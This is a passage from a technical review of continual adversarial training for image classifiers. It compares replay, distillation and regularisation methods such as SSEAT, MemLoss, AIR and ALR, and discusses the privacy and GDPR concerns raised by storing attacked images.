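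Replay compared less well with training from scratch on ImageNette, a ten-class selection of larger photographs from ImageNet. With ℓ2 first, final union accuracy was 41.40% with FT MAX and 55.31% with worst-case training from scratch. FT MAX kept most of the earlier protection against StAdv, with an accuracy of 68.28% compared with 70.70% from scratch. The gap was much larger under ℓ∞, where FT MAX scored 41.83% and training from scratch scored 56.94%, because the fine-tuned model hadn't learned ℓ∞ well enough. Longer fine-tuning raised its union accuracy to 44.76%, so the fix is probably not more replay.

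### The cost in computing time

FT Croce takes no longer than training on the newest attack alone, because both run one attack per batch. Its three updates took 7.0 hours in total, compared with 7.5 without replay. The times differ slightly because some attacks take longer to compute than others.

FT MAX gets slower as the list of attacks grows because it runs every known attack on every image. Its three updates took 4.00, 5.62 and 8.45 hours. Including the initial training, the full sequence took about 27 hours with FT MAX and 16 with FT Croce.

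Worst-case training from scratch took 61.09 hours for the final model alone. If a new attack appeared on Monday morning, the defender could deploy an FT MAX update that evening but would have to wait until Wednesday night for a model trained from scratch. Training from scratch gives higher union accuracy, by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and almost 14 points on ImageNette. Both procedures are much faster on ImageNette, where FT MAX takes 1.31 hours and training from scratch takes 14.60.

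Picking a random attack for each batch shortened training from scratch to 13.15 hours on CIFAR-10 and gave slightly higher union accuracy than FT Croce. This is a reasonable choice for a defender who can wait half a day, but the training must be repeated for every new attack. Dai and colleagues estimate that making a model robust to all four attacks takes roughly 17 hours with fine-tuning and 44 hours with retraining from scratch for each new attack.

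These timings are rough. The same worst-case training takes 61.09 hours in the main text but 55.54 in the appendix, which also gives 79.04 hours for the version with only three attacks. For models trained from scratch, Dai and colleagues count the time only up to the best-performing epoch (pass through the training data), which a developer wouldn't know in advance, but they count all ten epochs for fine-tuning. The comparison therefore favours training from scratch.

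Replaying stored images also takes little computation. According to the supplementary materials for *Robustness Under Data Scarcity*, SSEAT used 1,232 petaflops in total on ImageNet-1K (a petaflop here is a million billion calculations), while four adversarial training methods without its buffer used 1,244 to 1,335. Computing time is therefore a poor reason to prefer stored images to FT Croce. A better reason is that the defender may not have the old attack's code.

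### What stale examples can still teach

Training on stale examples does not expose the model to the alterations that would work best now, but it can protect against an attacker who reuses old examples or computes new ones on an outdated copy of the model. It may also teach the model something general about the attack, especially if the stored examples are numerous and varied.

*MemLoss* (Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2025) tested how much old attacked images add when the model also trains on fresh ones, using a single attack, PGD. Ordinary adversarial training computes new attacked images in every epoch and then discards them, but MemLoss saves them for one more epoch.

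Mahdi and colleagues first showed why replaying past attacks might help, using a small network that separates two groups of points on a plane. After epoch 116, the network's boundary had moved to fit the newest adversarial examples, and the network misclassified some examples from epoch 115 that it had previously got right. A model can therefore forget old adversarial examples even when the attack algorithm never changes.

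Their method adds a term to the training loss:

$$L=L_{\text{base}}+\beta'\,\big(1-p_y(x'_{\text{old}})\big)\;\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x'_{\text{old}})\big)$$

L_base is the loss of an existing method, x is the clean image and x′_old is its attacked version from the previous epoch. KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the model's class probabilities for the two images differ. The factor in brackets gives more weight to old examples for which the model assigns a low probability to the correct class. For example, the factor is 0.1 when that probability is 90% and 0.8 when it is 20%.

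Mahdi and colleagues added this term to TRADES and to HAT, another adversarial training method that tries to limit the loss of clean accuracy. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 (SVHN contains photographs of house numbers):

| Dataset | TRADES | TRADES with MemLoss | HAT | HAT with MemLoss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.84% | 49.79% | 47.41% | 49.24% |
| CIFAR-100 | 21.98% | 24.24% | 21.74% | 22.76% |
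| SVHN | 49.65% | 51.58% | 51.13% | 51.71% |

The gains are small but appear in all six comparisons. They nearly vanished on CIFAR-10 with other attack budgets. MemLoss raised TRADES's accuracy from 32.77% to 33.10% at 12/255, and from 68.99% to 69.14% under an ℓ2 attack. Mahdi and colleagues chose each model's best snapshot by its accuracy on the test set, which probably makes all the figures slightly too high.

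Keeping examples from several earlier epochs worked less well than keeping only the last epoch's, and it used more memory and computation. The worse performance would make sense if examples become less useful as the model changes, but Mahdi and colleagues didn't investigate the cause. In continual adversarial training, the stored examples may be several whole stages old. MemLoss gives some support for replaying recent examples alongside fresh ones, but it doesn't show that old examples can replace fresh ones.

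In *AT-AER*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026) also filter and reuse examples from earlier in training. In their experiments, the final model performed within one percentage point of the best model seen during training, so the usual late decline in robustness nearly disappeared. They changed the learning rate, weight decay and attack strength at the same time, and averaged the model's weights, so the reused examples account for only part of the improvement.

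### Overfitting a small buffer

A small buffer is also a problem because the model trains on the same few images repeatedly. SSEAT appears to train for 20 epochs on each attack, so an image from the first attack that survives every selection would be used about 100 times by the end of the fifth stage. With only six such images per class, a network can memorise them without staying robust to the attack on other photographs. Random flips and crops make memorising harder but don't add new photographs.

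MemLoss largely avoids this problem by keeping an attacked version of every training image. For CIFAR-10, that adds 50,000 images, or about 150 megabytes at one byte per colour value. Rerunning attacks on the full training set also avoids it, and alters each image in a new way every time.

Wang and colleagues criticise earlier continual methods for assuming plenty of attack data at every stage, and they retested SSEAT with ten attacked images per class. On CIFAR-10, SSEAT scored 60.03% under FGSM and 63.67% under PGD, apparently the first two attacks in the sequence, while ordinary PGD training scored 63.54% and 67.68%. SSEAT did better on the three later attacks, by 4.5 to 7.8 points. This pattern is disappointing because replay should help most with the oldest attacks, but it isn't conclusive, since PGD training is especially suited to FGSM and PGD attacks and would do well on them anyway.

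A developer can detect memorised images by keeping some stored attack images out of training. If the model does much better on the replayed images than on the held-out ones, it has overfitted the buffer.

This check doesn't detect a model that has learned to recognise the style of the stored alterations. SSEAT may have done so in the test where it scored higher under PGD than on clean images. Wang and colleagues had increased its attack data per stage tenfold, which raised its accuracy under PGD by almost 17 points. The test images were new to the model, but their alterations came from the same procedure as the stored ones. More stored data can therefore stop a model memorising individual images and still leave it vulnerable when the attack is run again on the current model. The developer can test for this only by rerunning the attack, which requires its code. A developer who has that code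 and still has the clean images could use FT Croce instead of storing attacked images.

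## Why does keeping past attack data raise privacy concerns?

An adversarial example within the usual perturbation budget looks like the original photograph, so anyone who opens a replay buffer of attacked faces can see the faces. The buffer also stores each image's correct label, which is the person's identity in face recognition and may be a diagnosis in a medical classifier. Keeping attacked passport photos or chest X-rays therefore means keeping personal data, a concern that doesn't arise with images of frogs or lorries.

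Concerns about the privacy of stored training data predate research on sequences of attacks. Farquhar and Gal (2019), in *Differentially Private Continual Learning*, gave the example of hospitals, which might not be able to keep patient data permanently. In their example, networks trained only on recent patients forget what they learned from earlier ones. Researchers who teach networks new classes in stages raise the same concern. Honda (2026), in *Adversarial Pseudo-replay for Exemplar-free Class-incremental Learning*, gives privacy and storage limits as the two reasons for not keeping old images.

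### Whose images end up in the buffer?

In experiments, researchers usually make attack data by altering their own training images, but a company running a real system may have to use images that other people sent it. CAD's defender, for instance, gets some of its labelled attack examples from users of the classifier.

Stored attack data can include photographs of people who are not attackers. Someone trying to fool a face recognition system may well upload a photograph of another person who has never dealt with the company. A detector can also flag an honest user's photograph by mistake. Neither person would expect the company to keep their picture for training, and an employee may have to look at it to label it correctly.

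The DDeR paper's privacy criticism doesn't fit the revised version of CAD very well, because that version keeps no attacked images after each stage, only one average feature vector per class and attack. Wang and colleagues, who designed CAD, did this to save memory and don't mention privacy as a reason. The criticism fits SSEAT better, since its buffer holds actual images.

### Breach and reuse

The simplest risk is that somebody steals the buffer. Even if it holds only 1,000 images, compared with 50,000 in the training set, a captured image may exist nowhere else in the company, so storing it creates a new risk. The company also has to keep the buffer, because the training program reads it at every later update.

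The company itself might also find new uses for the images. Labelled faces that it kept to defend its model could help to train a commercial product, or the police might want them. Encryption and strict access rules guard against theft but do little to stop the company from using the images for another purpose.

Even without privacy concerns, a defender would need to protect the buffer from tampering. In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) flipped stored labels in the buffer of a network intrusion detection system. At a budget of 1%, this cut the system's accuracy from 99.95% to 0.53%.

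### What an adversarially trained model gives away

Even if nobody gains access to the buffer, the trained model can leak information about the images stored there. In membership inference, an attacker who already has a photograph works out whether the model was trained on it. If the training set came from a hospital, finding that the photograph was used reveals that the person was once a patient there.

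In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) tested whether adversarial training makes it easier to tell if an image was in the training set. Half of the images they tried were, so blind guessing would be right 50% of the time. Their attacker guessed "member" when the model's confidence in the correct class was above a threshold. In a second version, the attacker altered the image with PGD before applying the threshold. The table gives the better result for each model. Yale Face contains photographs of 38 people under different lighting. The perturbation budget was 8/255 throughout.

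| Model | PGD accuracy on training images | PGD accuracy on test images | Correct membership guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Face, ordinary training | 4.53% | 2.92% | 55.85% |
| Yale Face, PGD training | 99.00% | 77.63% | 68.83% |
| Yale Face, TRADES | 99.42% | 83.85% | 65.59% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0% | 0% | 57.43% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 96.08% | 46.61% | 75.67% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 76.06% | 46.50% | 67.08% |

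Adversarial training made the attack easier on both datasets because it forces the model to give steady answers in a small region around each training image, and this steadiness carries over only partly to new images. An attacker can exploit the difference with a crude rule, guessing "member" whenever the model classifies the altered image correctly. On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model, this rule correctly identifies 96.08% of members and 53.39% of non-members, so it is right 74.7% of the time, almost as often as the threshold method.

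The 2026 survey *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* states that leakage increases with a model's robustness under both empirical and certified defences. Song and colleagues found that all six defences they tried, three of them certified, leaked more than ordinary training. But the results in the table suggest that leakage doesn't depend on robustness alone. The two robust CIFAR-10 models are almost equally robust on test images, yet the one trained with TRADES leaks much less. On Yale Face, the TRADES model is more robust than the PGD-trained model and still leaks less. Leakage rises with the gap between the two middle columns, which measures overfitting.

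Networks tend to overfit small replay buffers, which should make membership inference easier against the people whose data the buffers hold. This is a prediction, because Song and colleagues didn't test replay.

Their percentages can also be misleading. Suppose an attacker has 10,000 photographs, of which only 100 were in the training set. The crude rule would flag about 96 of those 100, along with some 4,600 others, so only 2% of the flagged photographs would be from the training set. Newer attacks, however, set a separate threshold for each image and focus on the cases where membership can be inferred with near certainty. People whose images are unusual face a higher risk than the average.

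### Rebuilding a face from the model

In a more alarming attack, called model inversion, the attacker tries to produce a picture of someone in the training set. The attacker has full access to a face recognition model and adjusts an artificial image until the model strongly recognises it as a particular person. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) ran such attacks on models trained with celebrity photographs. A separate recognition network identified the right person in 88% of the reconstructions from an undefended model.

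Several existing defences lowered this figure considerably. For three of them, Torp and colleagues found an almost perfectly linear trade-off with robustness. Each percentage-point drop in successful reconstructions came with a loss of 0.31 to 5.4 points of robust accuracy, depending on the size of the attack. They then ran adversarial training in reverse, teaching a model to rely on fragile patterns that people can't see, and successful reconstructions fell from 84% to 6.5%. They attribute this to robust models relying on features that are also meaningful to people, which an attacker can turn back into a recognisable face.

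If they are right, part of the privacy risk comes from robustness itself and has little to do with replay. Two of their other experiments also suggest this. A model that had memorised its training set with scrambled labels yielded no useful reconstructions, and deleting more than 97% of the pixels from every training image gave no significant extra protection. A defender who deleted the replay buffer might therefore make membership inference harder but leave the faces just as easy to reconstruct. The same would apply to AIR and DDeR, which store no images.

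Their intervention made models less robust, so it supports the claim that lowering robustness makes reconstruction harder more directly than the claim that raising robustness makes it easier. Nobody has yet shown how much easier reconstruction becomes as a model learns to resist a second or third attack.

### Does replay stop a model forgetting individual images?

Catastrophic forgetting can help protect privacy. If a model loses what it learned from an old photograph, an attacker may no longer be able to tell that the photograph was in the training data. Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* by running membership inference attacks repeatedly during training. They count an image as forgotten once the attacks' success falls to a chosen level, such as that of random guessing.

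In one test, researchers inserted a batch of extra images into the training of an ImageNet classifier at epoch 50, repeated it ten times, and never used it again. A privacy attack on those images was very precise at first, but its precision fell to about 65% over the next ten epochs. In a speech recognition model, planted phrases became about 330 times harder to guess within 10,000 training steps of their last use.

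The model forgot images more slowly when it had seen them more often. The privacy attack's precision took about 20,000 steps to drop below 70% for images repeated ten times, but at most 200 steps for images used once. The model was also slower to forget images that were hard to classify. Adversarial images are hard to classify by design, so the model may forget them more slowly than clean ones, though Jagielski and colleagues didn't test this.

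Replay counteracts this kind of forgetting because the model trains on old images repeatedly and until late in training. If an image stayed in SSEAT's buffer for five stages, the model would train on it about 100 times, the last time just before release. Without replay, the model would train on it 20 times and then train for 80 epochs without it.

Dataset size also affects how much a model forgets. Jagielski and colleagues advise using a training set so large that thousands of steps pass between an example's last use and the model's release. SSEAT trains on about 2,000 images at a time, including stored ones. With batches of 128, one pass takes only 16 steps, so the model sees each stored image again roughly every 16 steps. Even if SSEAT dropped an image after the first stage, the model would train for only about 1,250 more steps by the end of the fifth. With so little data, a model might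 not forget much even without replay.

Continual training also helps the attacker because the company releases a new model after every stage, and membership inference works better when an attacker can compare successive versions. Jagielski and colleagues released only the final model in their tests, so their results probably understate the privacy risk of a defence that is updated in public. They also point out that a failed attack can't prove that a model has forgotten anything. In a small experiment where the attacker knew the exact order of the training data, the attack was still 97% accurate after 95 epochs.

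In *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025) provide the closest measurement on replay itself. They taught a network the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 in ten stages. They identified training images that a network tends to classify correctly only if it has trained on them, and tracked the network's accuracy on those images. With a buffer of 500 old images, accuracy on the identified images dropped sharply after two further stages. With unlimited access to old data, it stayed high to the end. With distillation and no buffer, it fell a long way but not immediately to zero, so the network seems to have retained some trace of the old images.

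These results fit the idea that replay preserves memorised details, and that more replay preserves more of them. But Kozal and colleagues measured accuracy and didn't run a privacy attack. Jagielski and colleagues warn that a model may misclassify an old image and still retain detectable traces of it.

No paper on successive attacks appears to have measured privacy loss. A researcher could do so without much difficulty by adding marked photographs to the first stage's training data, keeping them in the replay buffer in one run and dropping them in another, and trying membership inference after every update. Comparing the two runs would show how much of the leak comes from replay and how much from adversarial training in general.

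### How repeated use adds up

Differential privacy offers a way to limit the leak in advance. It requires that a training procedure A behave almost the same whether or not any one person's data is included:

$$\Pr[A(D)\in O]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in O]+\delta$$

D and D′ are datasets that differ in one example, and O is any set of possible trained models. A small ε means strong privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Developers usually meet the condition by adding random noise during training.

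Each time the procedure uses an example, this protection weakens. Suppose each stage that uses an image has ε = 1 and δ = 0. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that the image was used can become at most 73% sure after one stage. If the image stays in the buffer for five stages, the total ε is 5 and the limit rises to 99.3%. These limits are worst cases, and the attacker may learn far less. More refined accounting gives a smaller total ε, but it still grows with each stage.

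Lai, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Lifelong DP*, analysed this for continual learning in general. One might hope that the total cost would be no more than that of the most expensive stage, since each stage brings different people's data. They show that this is wrong when the developer releases a model after every stage and keeps reading a memory of old data. The safe estimate is a sum over all m stages:

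$$\varepsilon=\sum_{\tau=1}^{m}\big(\varepsilon_{D_\tau}+\varepsilon_{M_\tau}\big)$$

The first term is the privacy loss from the new data at stage τ, and the second is the privacy loss from reading the memory. Nobody knows in advance how many attacks will appear, so a defender who fixes the total will eventually have to stop training.

Lai and colleagues address this by adding the noise to the data before training and storing only the noisy version. Any number of later stages can then reread the stored data without using more of the privacy budget. They tested this on two image datasets and on human activity recognition, but not on a sequence of attacks.

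Sharing a summary of old data also causes some privacy loss. *Canonicalized Stable-List Replay for Private Federated Continual Learning over Language-Model Embeddings* (2026) reports a bound on this loss (ε) for releasing its replay summaries and notes that a complete system must add the privacy loss from training. A figure for the replay buffer alone therefore understates the total. SSEAT, CAD, AIR and DDeR don't offer this kind of guarantee for either the buffer or training.

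### What European law requires

Zhou and Hua say that legal restrictions may prevent access to old attack data, but they don't name a law. In the European Union, the main one is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers information about any identifiable person, including most photographs of faces. Article 9 sets a stricter rule for health data and for biometric data used to identify people, forbidding their processing unless a listed exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

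Under Article 5 of the GDPR, an organisation must collect personal data for specific purposes and may not reuse it for incompatible ones. Someone who uploads a photograph to unlock an account has not obviously offered it for training. A company could address this by telling users at the start that it keeps some uploads to improve its defences, but that doesn't help when an attacker uploads somebody else's photograph.

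The same article allows an organisation to keep data in identifiable form "for no longer than is necessary" for its purpose. This limit is hard to apply to replay, because attackers can always reuse an old attack, so a defender could argue that it will always need stored examples. A defender would do better to check at each update whether the old images still improve protection, and delete them if they don't.

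Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in certain cases, such as when the organisation no longer needs it, or when they withdraw consent and there is no other legal basis for keeping it. A company can easily delete an image from a buffer if it can tell whose it is, but removing the image's influence from a model trained on it is much harder, and the regulation doesn't specify whether a trained model counts as personal data. An attacker with copies of the model from before and after the deletion may be able to work out what was deleted.

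The regulation makes some allowance for security. Recital 49, part of its explanatory introduction, says that an organisation has a legitimate interest in processing personal data to protect networks and information systems, as far as this is "strictly necessary and proportionate". Its examples include stopping malicious code and denial-of-service attacks. Defending a face recognition login against adversarial examples seems similar enough to qualify, though the recital doesn't mention it. But the company must still weigh its interest against those of the people in the images, and a legitimate interest alone is not one of the exceptions for health or biometric data.

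Under the "strictly necessary" standard, a defender has a real argument for keeping the images if replay protects a system clearly better than a method that stores none, but it is hard to argue that the images are necessary if the two work about equally well.

### How much does replay add to the risk?

Many defenders already lawfully hold their full training set. For them, keeping a buffer of attacked copies adds very little privacy risk, because a thief who could steal the buffer could probably steal the originals too. Deleting the copies while keeping the originals would do little to protect privacy.

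The argument about repetition is also weaker in this case. Dai and colleagues, for example, apply every attack to the same training photographs, so their models train on each photograph again at every stage, with or without replay. Replay changes which alterations the models train on, but not who is in the pictures. Much the same is true of a method like AIR if it applies each new attack to the same originals.

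This reply is convincing for a company that trains on its own permanent collection. It fails for Farquhar and Gal's hospital, which may have to delete the originals, and for a defender who captures attack images from users. In both cases, the buffer may hold the only remaining copy of a person's data.

Public images can still raise privacy concerns, since the people in them may never have agreed to appear in a dataset. ImageNet's maintainers describe preserving people's privacy as an emerging problem for computer vision. Even so, the argument that research harms nobody when it uses public images is mostly fair, and the GDPR allows longer storage for scientific research if there are suitable safeguards.

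A defender can also keep captured images only briefly. Once a company has worked out how a new attack operates, it can run the attack on photographs of consenting people and delete the captured images. This would remove most of the legal difficulty, and the new examples would be better training material than the old ones. This approach doesn't work if the company can't reproduce the attack.

### Why its creators withdrew 80 Million Tiny Images

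80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset of very small pictures from internet search engines, has been withdrawn. In their supplementary material, Mi and colleagues attribute the withdrawal to "privacy violations". The dataset was the main outside source of images for an early attempt by Chen and colleagues to make continual learning robust. That work combined adversarial training with distillation and a large supply of unlabelled images, and its network learned new classes rather than new attacks.

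The creators gave a different reason when they took the dataset offline in the summer of 2020. In a statement quoted by The Next Web (2020), they said it "contains some derogatory terms as categories and offensive images". They blamed automatic collection based on a list of nouns, and said the pictures were too many and too small to check by eye.

VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reports that the collection also included photographs taken up women's skirts without their consent. Mi and colleagues are therefore right that it violated people's privacy, but its creators gave a different reason for withdrawing it. The case is also not evidence that replay leaks data, because the problems were in how the images were collected and labelled.

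Researchers may later be asked to delete data they have stored. When the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset was withdrawn, its creators asked researchers to stop using it and delete every copy, which would have included any replay buffer filled from it. CIFAR-10, which most of the experiments with sequences of attacks use, is a subset of the same collection with separately made labels, and it remains in use.

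## Can augmentation, distillation or regularisation replace stored attack data?

These methods can replace stored attack data when the attacks are similar. AIR, which combines augmentation with distillation, kept nearly all of a CIFAR-10 classifier's protection against PGD while training it to resist FGSM, without using old attack images. It did much worse when an attack that makes small pixel changes followed a patch attack. Dai and colleagues' logit regularisation also reduces forgetting, but rerunning the old attacks gave higher union accuracy in all six of their four-attack sequences.

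### How AIR makes its replay data

AIR uses a frozen copy of the previous stage's model and images altered by the current attack. Zhou and Hua argue against the simplest form of distillation, which would match the two models' outputs on these images, for two reasons. First, each image would have two targets, its correct label and the old model's output, and these may conflict. If the new attack makes the old model classify a cat as "dog", the label trains the new model to answer "cat" while distillation trains it to answer "dog". Second, the images are still adversarial, which makes them hard to fit without forgetting.

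AIR therefore distils on altered copies. It makes one set by adding random noise to the current batch of attack images X and then transforming them:

$$X_{\text{IR}}=\mathcal{T}(X+\lambda r)$$

Here r is Gaussian noise, λ sets its strength, and 𝒯 randomly rotates, crops, flips or partly erases the image. The noise disrupts the attack's carefully chosen pattern, but the image still shows a cat. Zhou and Hua call this isotropic replay. Its loss, L_IR, is the KL divergence between the two models' class probabilities on these copies.

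AIR makes another set by shuffling the batch and blending each image with the one that lands in its place:

$$X_{\text{AR}}=\alpha X+(1-\alpha)X_{\text{shuffle}},\qquad \alpha\sim U[0.3,\,0.7]$$

The weight α is random, but each image contributes at least 30% of the blend. Zhou and Hua call this anisotropic replay because blending changes what the picture shows, and they compare a mixture of a lion and a tiger to a liger. They expect the blends to fill gaps between the training images and to prepare the model for unfamiliar features in later attacks.

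### Why the old model classifies the blend

Mixup, the standard blending method, also blends the labels. AIR could similarly run the old model on the two images separately and average its outputs, using the same weights that blended the images. Zhou and Hua tried this and found that training sometimes collapsed. They attribute this to errors in the old model's outputs, which averaging can compound. Neural networks are also nonlinear, so a model's output for a blend generally differs from the average of its outputs for the two images.

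Suppose the only classes are "cat" and "dog". The old model gives "cat" a probability of 90% for one image and 20% for another, so the averaged target for an equal blend of the two is 55%. But the old model might give "cat" 80% when shown the blend itself. Training towards 55% would then change the behaviour that distillation is supposed to preserve, and even an exact copy of the old model would have a loss of about 0.16.

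AIR avoids this by using the old model's output on the blended image as the target, so an exact copy of the old model has zero loss. This loss is called L_AR.

### The full loss

The last component compares the current model with itself:

$$L_{\text{reg}}=\tfrac12\sum_{k=1}^{2}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_t^{\,k}(x)\,\|\,f_t^{\,k}(x')\big)$$

Here x is a current attack image and x′ is its noisy, transformed copy. The program runs the model twice, each time with a different random part of the network switched off, and k numbers the runs. This technique, called R-Drop, discourages the model from relying on a few specific features. The full loss is

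$$L_{\text{AIR}}=L_{\text{AT}}+\lambda_{\text{SD}}\,(L_{\text{IR}}+L_{\text{AR}})+\lambda_{\text{reg}}\,L_{\text{reg}}$$

L_AT is the ordinary adversarial training loss on the new attack with correct labels, and the two λs are adjustable weights.

L_reg ties the current model's output for an attack image to its output for the noisy copy, which L_IR ties to the old model's output. No term contains an old attack image, so AIR preserves protection against the old attack only if images altered by that attack are similar enough to the replay data. That similarity is a reasonable assumption when both attacks make small pixel changes to the same kind of photograph.

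The chain can also pass on mistakes. If the old model misclassifies a noisy copy, L_IR trains the new model to make the same mistake, and L_reg then pulls the new model's output for the attack image away from the correct label.

### AIR compared with simpler remedies

Zhou and Hua compared AIR with three existing methods. The table gives final accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on PGD and then FGSM:

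| Method | Under PGD (old attack) | Under FGSM (new attack) |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 17.14% | 60.24% |
| Less-forgetting learning | 24.18% | 46.71% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 24.44% | 45.18% |
| Feature extraction | 42.51% | 44.54% |
| AIR | 43.00% | 52.26% |
| Joint training | 42.56% | 49.81% |

Elastic weight consolidation, the standard form of parameter regularisation, adds a penalty to the new task's loss:

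$$L=L_{\text{new}}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j F_j\,\big(\theta_j-\theta_j^{\text{old}}\big)^2$$

F_j estimates the importance of parameter j. If one parameter has an F of 100 and another has an F of 1, moving the first by 0.1 adds the same penalty as moving the second by 1. In the SSEAT paper, Wang and colleagues remark that this kind of regularisation does poorly over many tasks. It already did poorly with two tasks on CIFAR-10.

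Less-forgetting learning is a form of distillation that keeps the new model's internal features close to the old model's on the current images. It makes no noisy copies or blends of those images, and it kept only 24.18% accuracy under PGD. This suggests that AIR's altered images matter, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect, because AIR also matches outputs instead of features. When Zhou and Hua tested AIR's components separately, the noisy copies and the blends each improved accuracy under PGD, and the regulariser improved it under both attacks.

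Feature extraction, which retrains only the final layers, came within half a point of AIR under PGD. The gap was 49 of 10,000 test images, which could easily be chance. Feature extraction beat AIR in some other sequences. When the model trained on PGD and then on clean images, feature extraction scored 45.54% under PGD and AIR 41.21%. In the sequence PGD, FGSM, clean images, feature extraction was ahead by 2.1 points under PGD and 1.2 under FGSM, though AIR did better on clean images.

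A developer who has already trained against a strong attack, and expects only weaker attacks of the same kind, could use feature extraction, which freezes the learned features, and do almost as well as with AIR. But attackers have no reason to limit themselves to weaker attacks. When PGD, the stronger attack, came after FGSM, feature extraction scored 24.88% under PGD and AIR scored 44.12%. AIR's main advantage over feature extraction is that it works whether the stronger attack comes first or second.

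The results also vary by dataset. This table gives accuracy under PGD after training on PGD and then FGSM:

| Dataset | No remedy | Elastic weight consolidation | Feature extraction | AIR | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.56% | 94.77% | 95.23% | 96.25% | 94.29% |
| CIFAR-10 | 17.14% | 24.44% | 42.51% | 43.00% | 42.56% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.89% | 20.16% | 19.54% | 23.40% | 21.45% |
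| Tiny-ImageNet | 3.18% | not reported | not reported | 21.07% | 28.34% |

On MNIST, the three remedies in the table kept roughly 95% accuracy under PGD, but less-forgetting learning kept only 25.05%. On CIFAR-100, models forgot almost nothing even without a remedy. AIR beat joint training on three of the four datasets. Zhou and Hua suggest this may be because training on one attack helps prepare the model for the next.

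PGD accuracy probably overstates AIR's robustness slightly. Under AutoAttack, the AIR model scored 29.33% after the CIFAR-10 sequence, compared with 34.71% for a model trained only on PGD. AIR had therefore lost some protection that the PGD test didn't detect, although the model without a remedy had lost almost all of its protection.

Another possible problem is catastrophic overfitting. FGSM training can by itself destroy protection against PGD, and added noise can help prevent this. Some of AIR's benefit in this sequence may come from preventing that collapse, but not all of it can, because AIR also helped in sequences without FGSM. For example, when training on clean images followed training on PGD, AIR raised final accuracy under PGD from 15.19% to 41.21%.

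Zhou and Hua warn that AIR's performance may fluctuate and suggest monitoring training to select a better model. If this means checking accuracy under the old attack, the developer needs the old attack's code or stored examples, which AIR is supposed to make unnecessary.

### What happens when the attacks differ widely?

In the DDeR paper, Wang and colleagues object that AIR "may fail" when attacks produce very different kinds of images. They don't test this, and AIR's main experiments can't settle it because they use only clean images and two attacks, FGSM and PGD, that both make small changes to pixel values.

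The supplement to the AIR paper has better evidence, which partly supports the objection. Zhou and Hua tested AIR with an adversarial patch, which alters one small region of the image. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under the first attack after training on the second. The last column is the share of the gap between no remedy and joint training that AIR closed.

| Sequence | No remedy | AIR | Joint training | Gap closed |
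|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, then FGSM | 17.14% | 43.00% | 42.56% | all |
| FGSM, then patch | 21.31% | 40.75% | 43.83% | 86% |
| ℓ∞ PGD, then ℓ2 PGD | 21.88% | 40.11% | 44.84% | 79% |
| PGD at 80/255, then at 8/255 | 10.89% | 29.09% | 36.57% | 71% |
| Patch, then FGSM | 17.19% | 30.46% | 57.76% | 33% |

AIR preserved most of the protection against FGSM while the model learned to resist patches, but it did badly in the opposite order. A likely reason is that its replay data for the FGSM stage consists of copies of FGSM images, which contain noise and the occasional blanked-out region but nothing like an adversarial patch.

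A longer sequence shows a similar weakness. Zhou and Hua trained a model on clean images, AutoAttack, patches, FGSM and PGD, in that order. Its final accuracy under the patch attack was 48.32% with AIR, 40.04% without a remedy and 61.24% with joint training. In the reverse order, AIR scored 68.28% under the patch attack, but only the relatively simple, pre-generated AutoAttack images and clean images came after the patches.

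Large pixel differences alone don't make AIR fail. In a test with ordinary image corruptions, a model learned to handle altered contrast and then random noise. With AIR, it kept 76.58% accuracy on the altered-contrast images, compared with 53.48% without any remedy for forgetting and 84.39% with joint training. But unlike attacks, these corruptions don't target the model's weaknesses.

The objection is therefore plausible and has some support, but only from one type of attack. Zhou and Hua didn't test attacks that warp or recolour the image. Warping would be a good next test because Dai and colleagues' model forgot warping attacks most severely.

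### Penalising movement of the logits

Dai and colleagues don't try to imitate old attacks or match an old model. They train the model so that attacks can't move its logits far from their values for the clean image. Their theorem, in a shorter notation, is

$$L_1-L_2\;\le\;M\,(d_1+d_2)+D$$

L₁ and L₂ are the same model's losses under two attacks, and L₁ is the larger. d₁ and d₂ are the largest distances that the first and second attacks can move the logits, averaged over a sample of images. As before, M limits how fast the loss can change with the logits, and D allows for the limited size of the sample.

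The proof uses the triangle inequality. The two attacks turn the same clean image into two different altered images, whose losses differ by at most M times the distance between their logits. That distance is at most the sum of their distances from the clean image's logits, which is at most d₁ + d₂ on average.

For the usual cross-entropy loss, M is about 1.41. Suppose one attack moves the logits by at most 0.5 on average and another by at most 1.5. If we ignore D, the two losses can differ by at most 1.41 × 2, or about 2.8. If regularisation reduces these distances to 0.2 and 0.4, the limit falls to about 0.85.

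This limits the gap between the losses, but not their level. Losses of 3.0 and 3.6 are within the 0.85 limit, just as losses of 0.3 and 0.9 are. A classifier that gives the same logits for every image has no gap, yet it gets only 10% of CIFAR-10 images right. A corollary limits how far the loss under the worse of the two attacks can rise above the clean loss, so a model with low clean loss and stable logits must do reasonably well under both attacks.

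The theorem also doesn't directly limit forgetting, which is the change in one attack's loss between two models. It only compares two attacks on the same model, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover forgetting. The theorem doesn't apply to accuracy either, since accuracy can jump when a tiny change in the logits produces a different top class.

Their method, adversarial ℓ2 regularisation (ALR), adds this penalty to the adversarial training loss, multiplied by an adjustable weight:

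$$R_{\text{ALR}}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{x'\in C(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2$$

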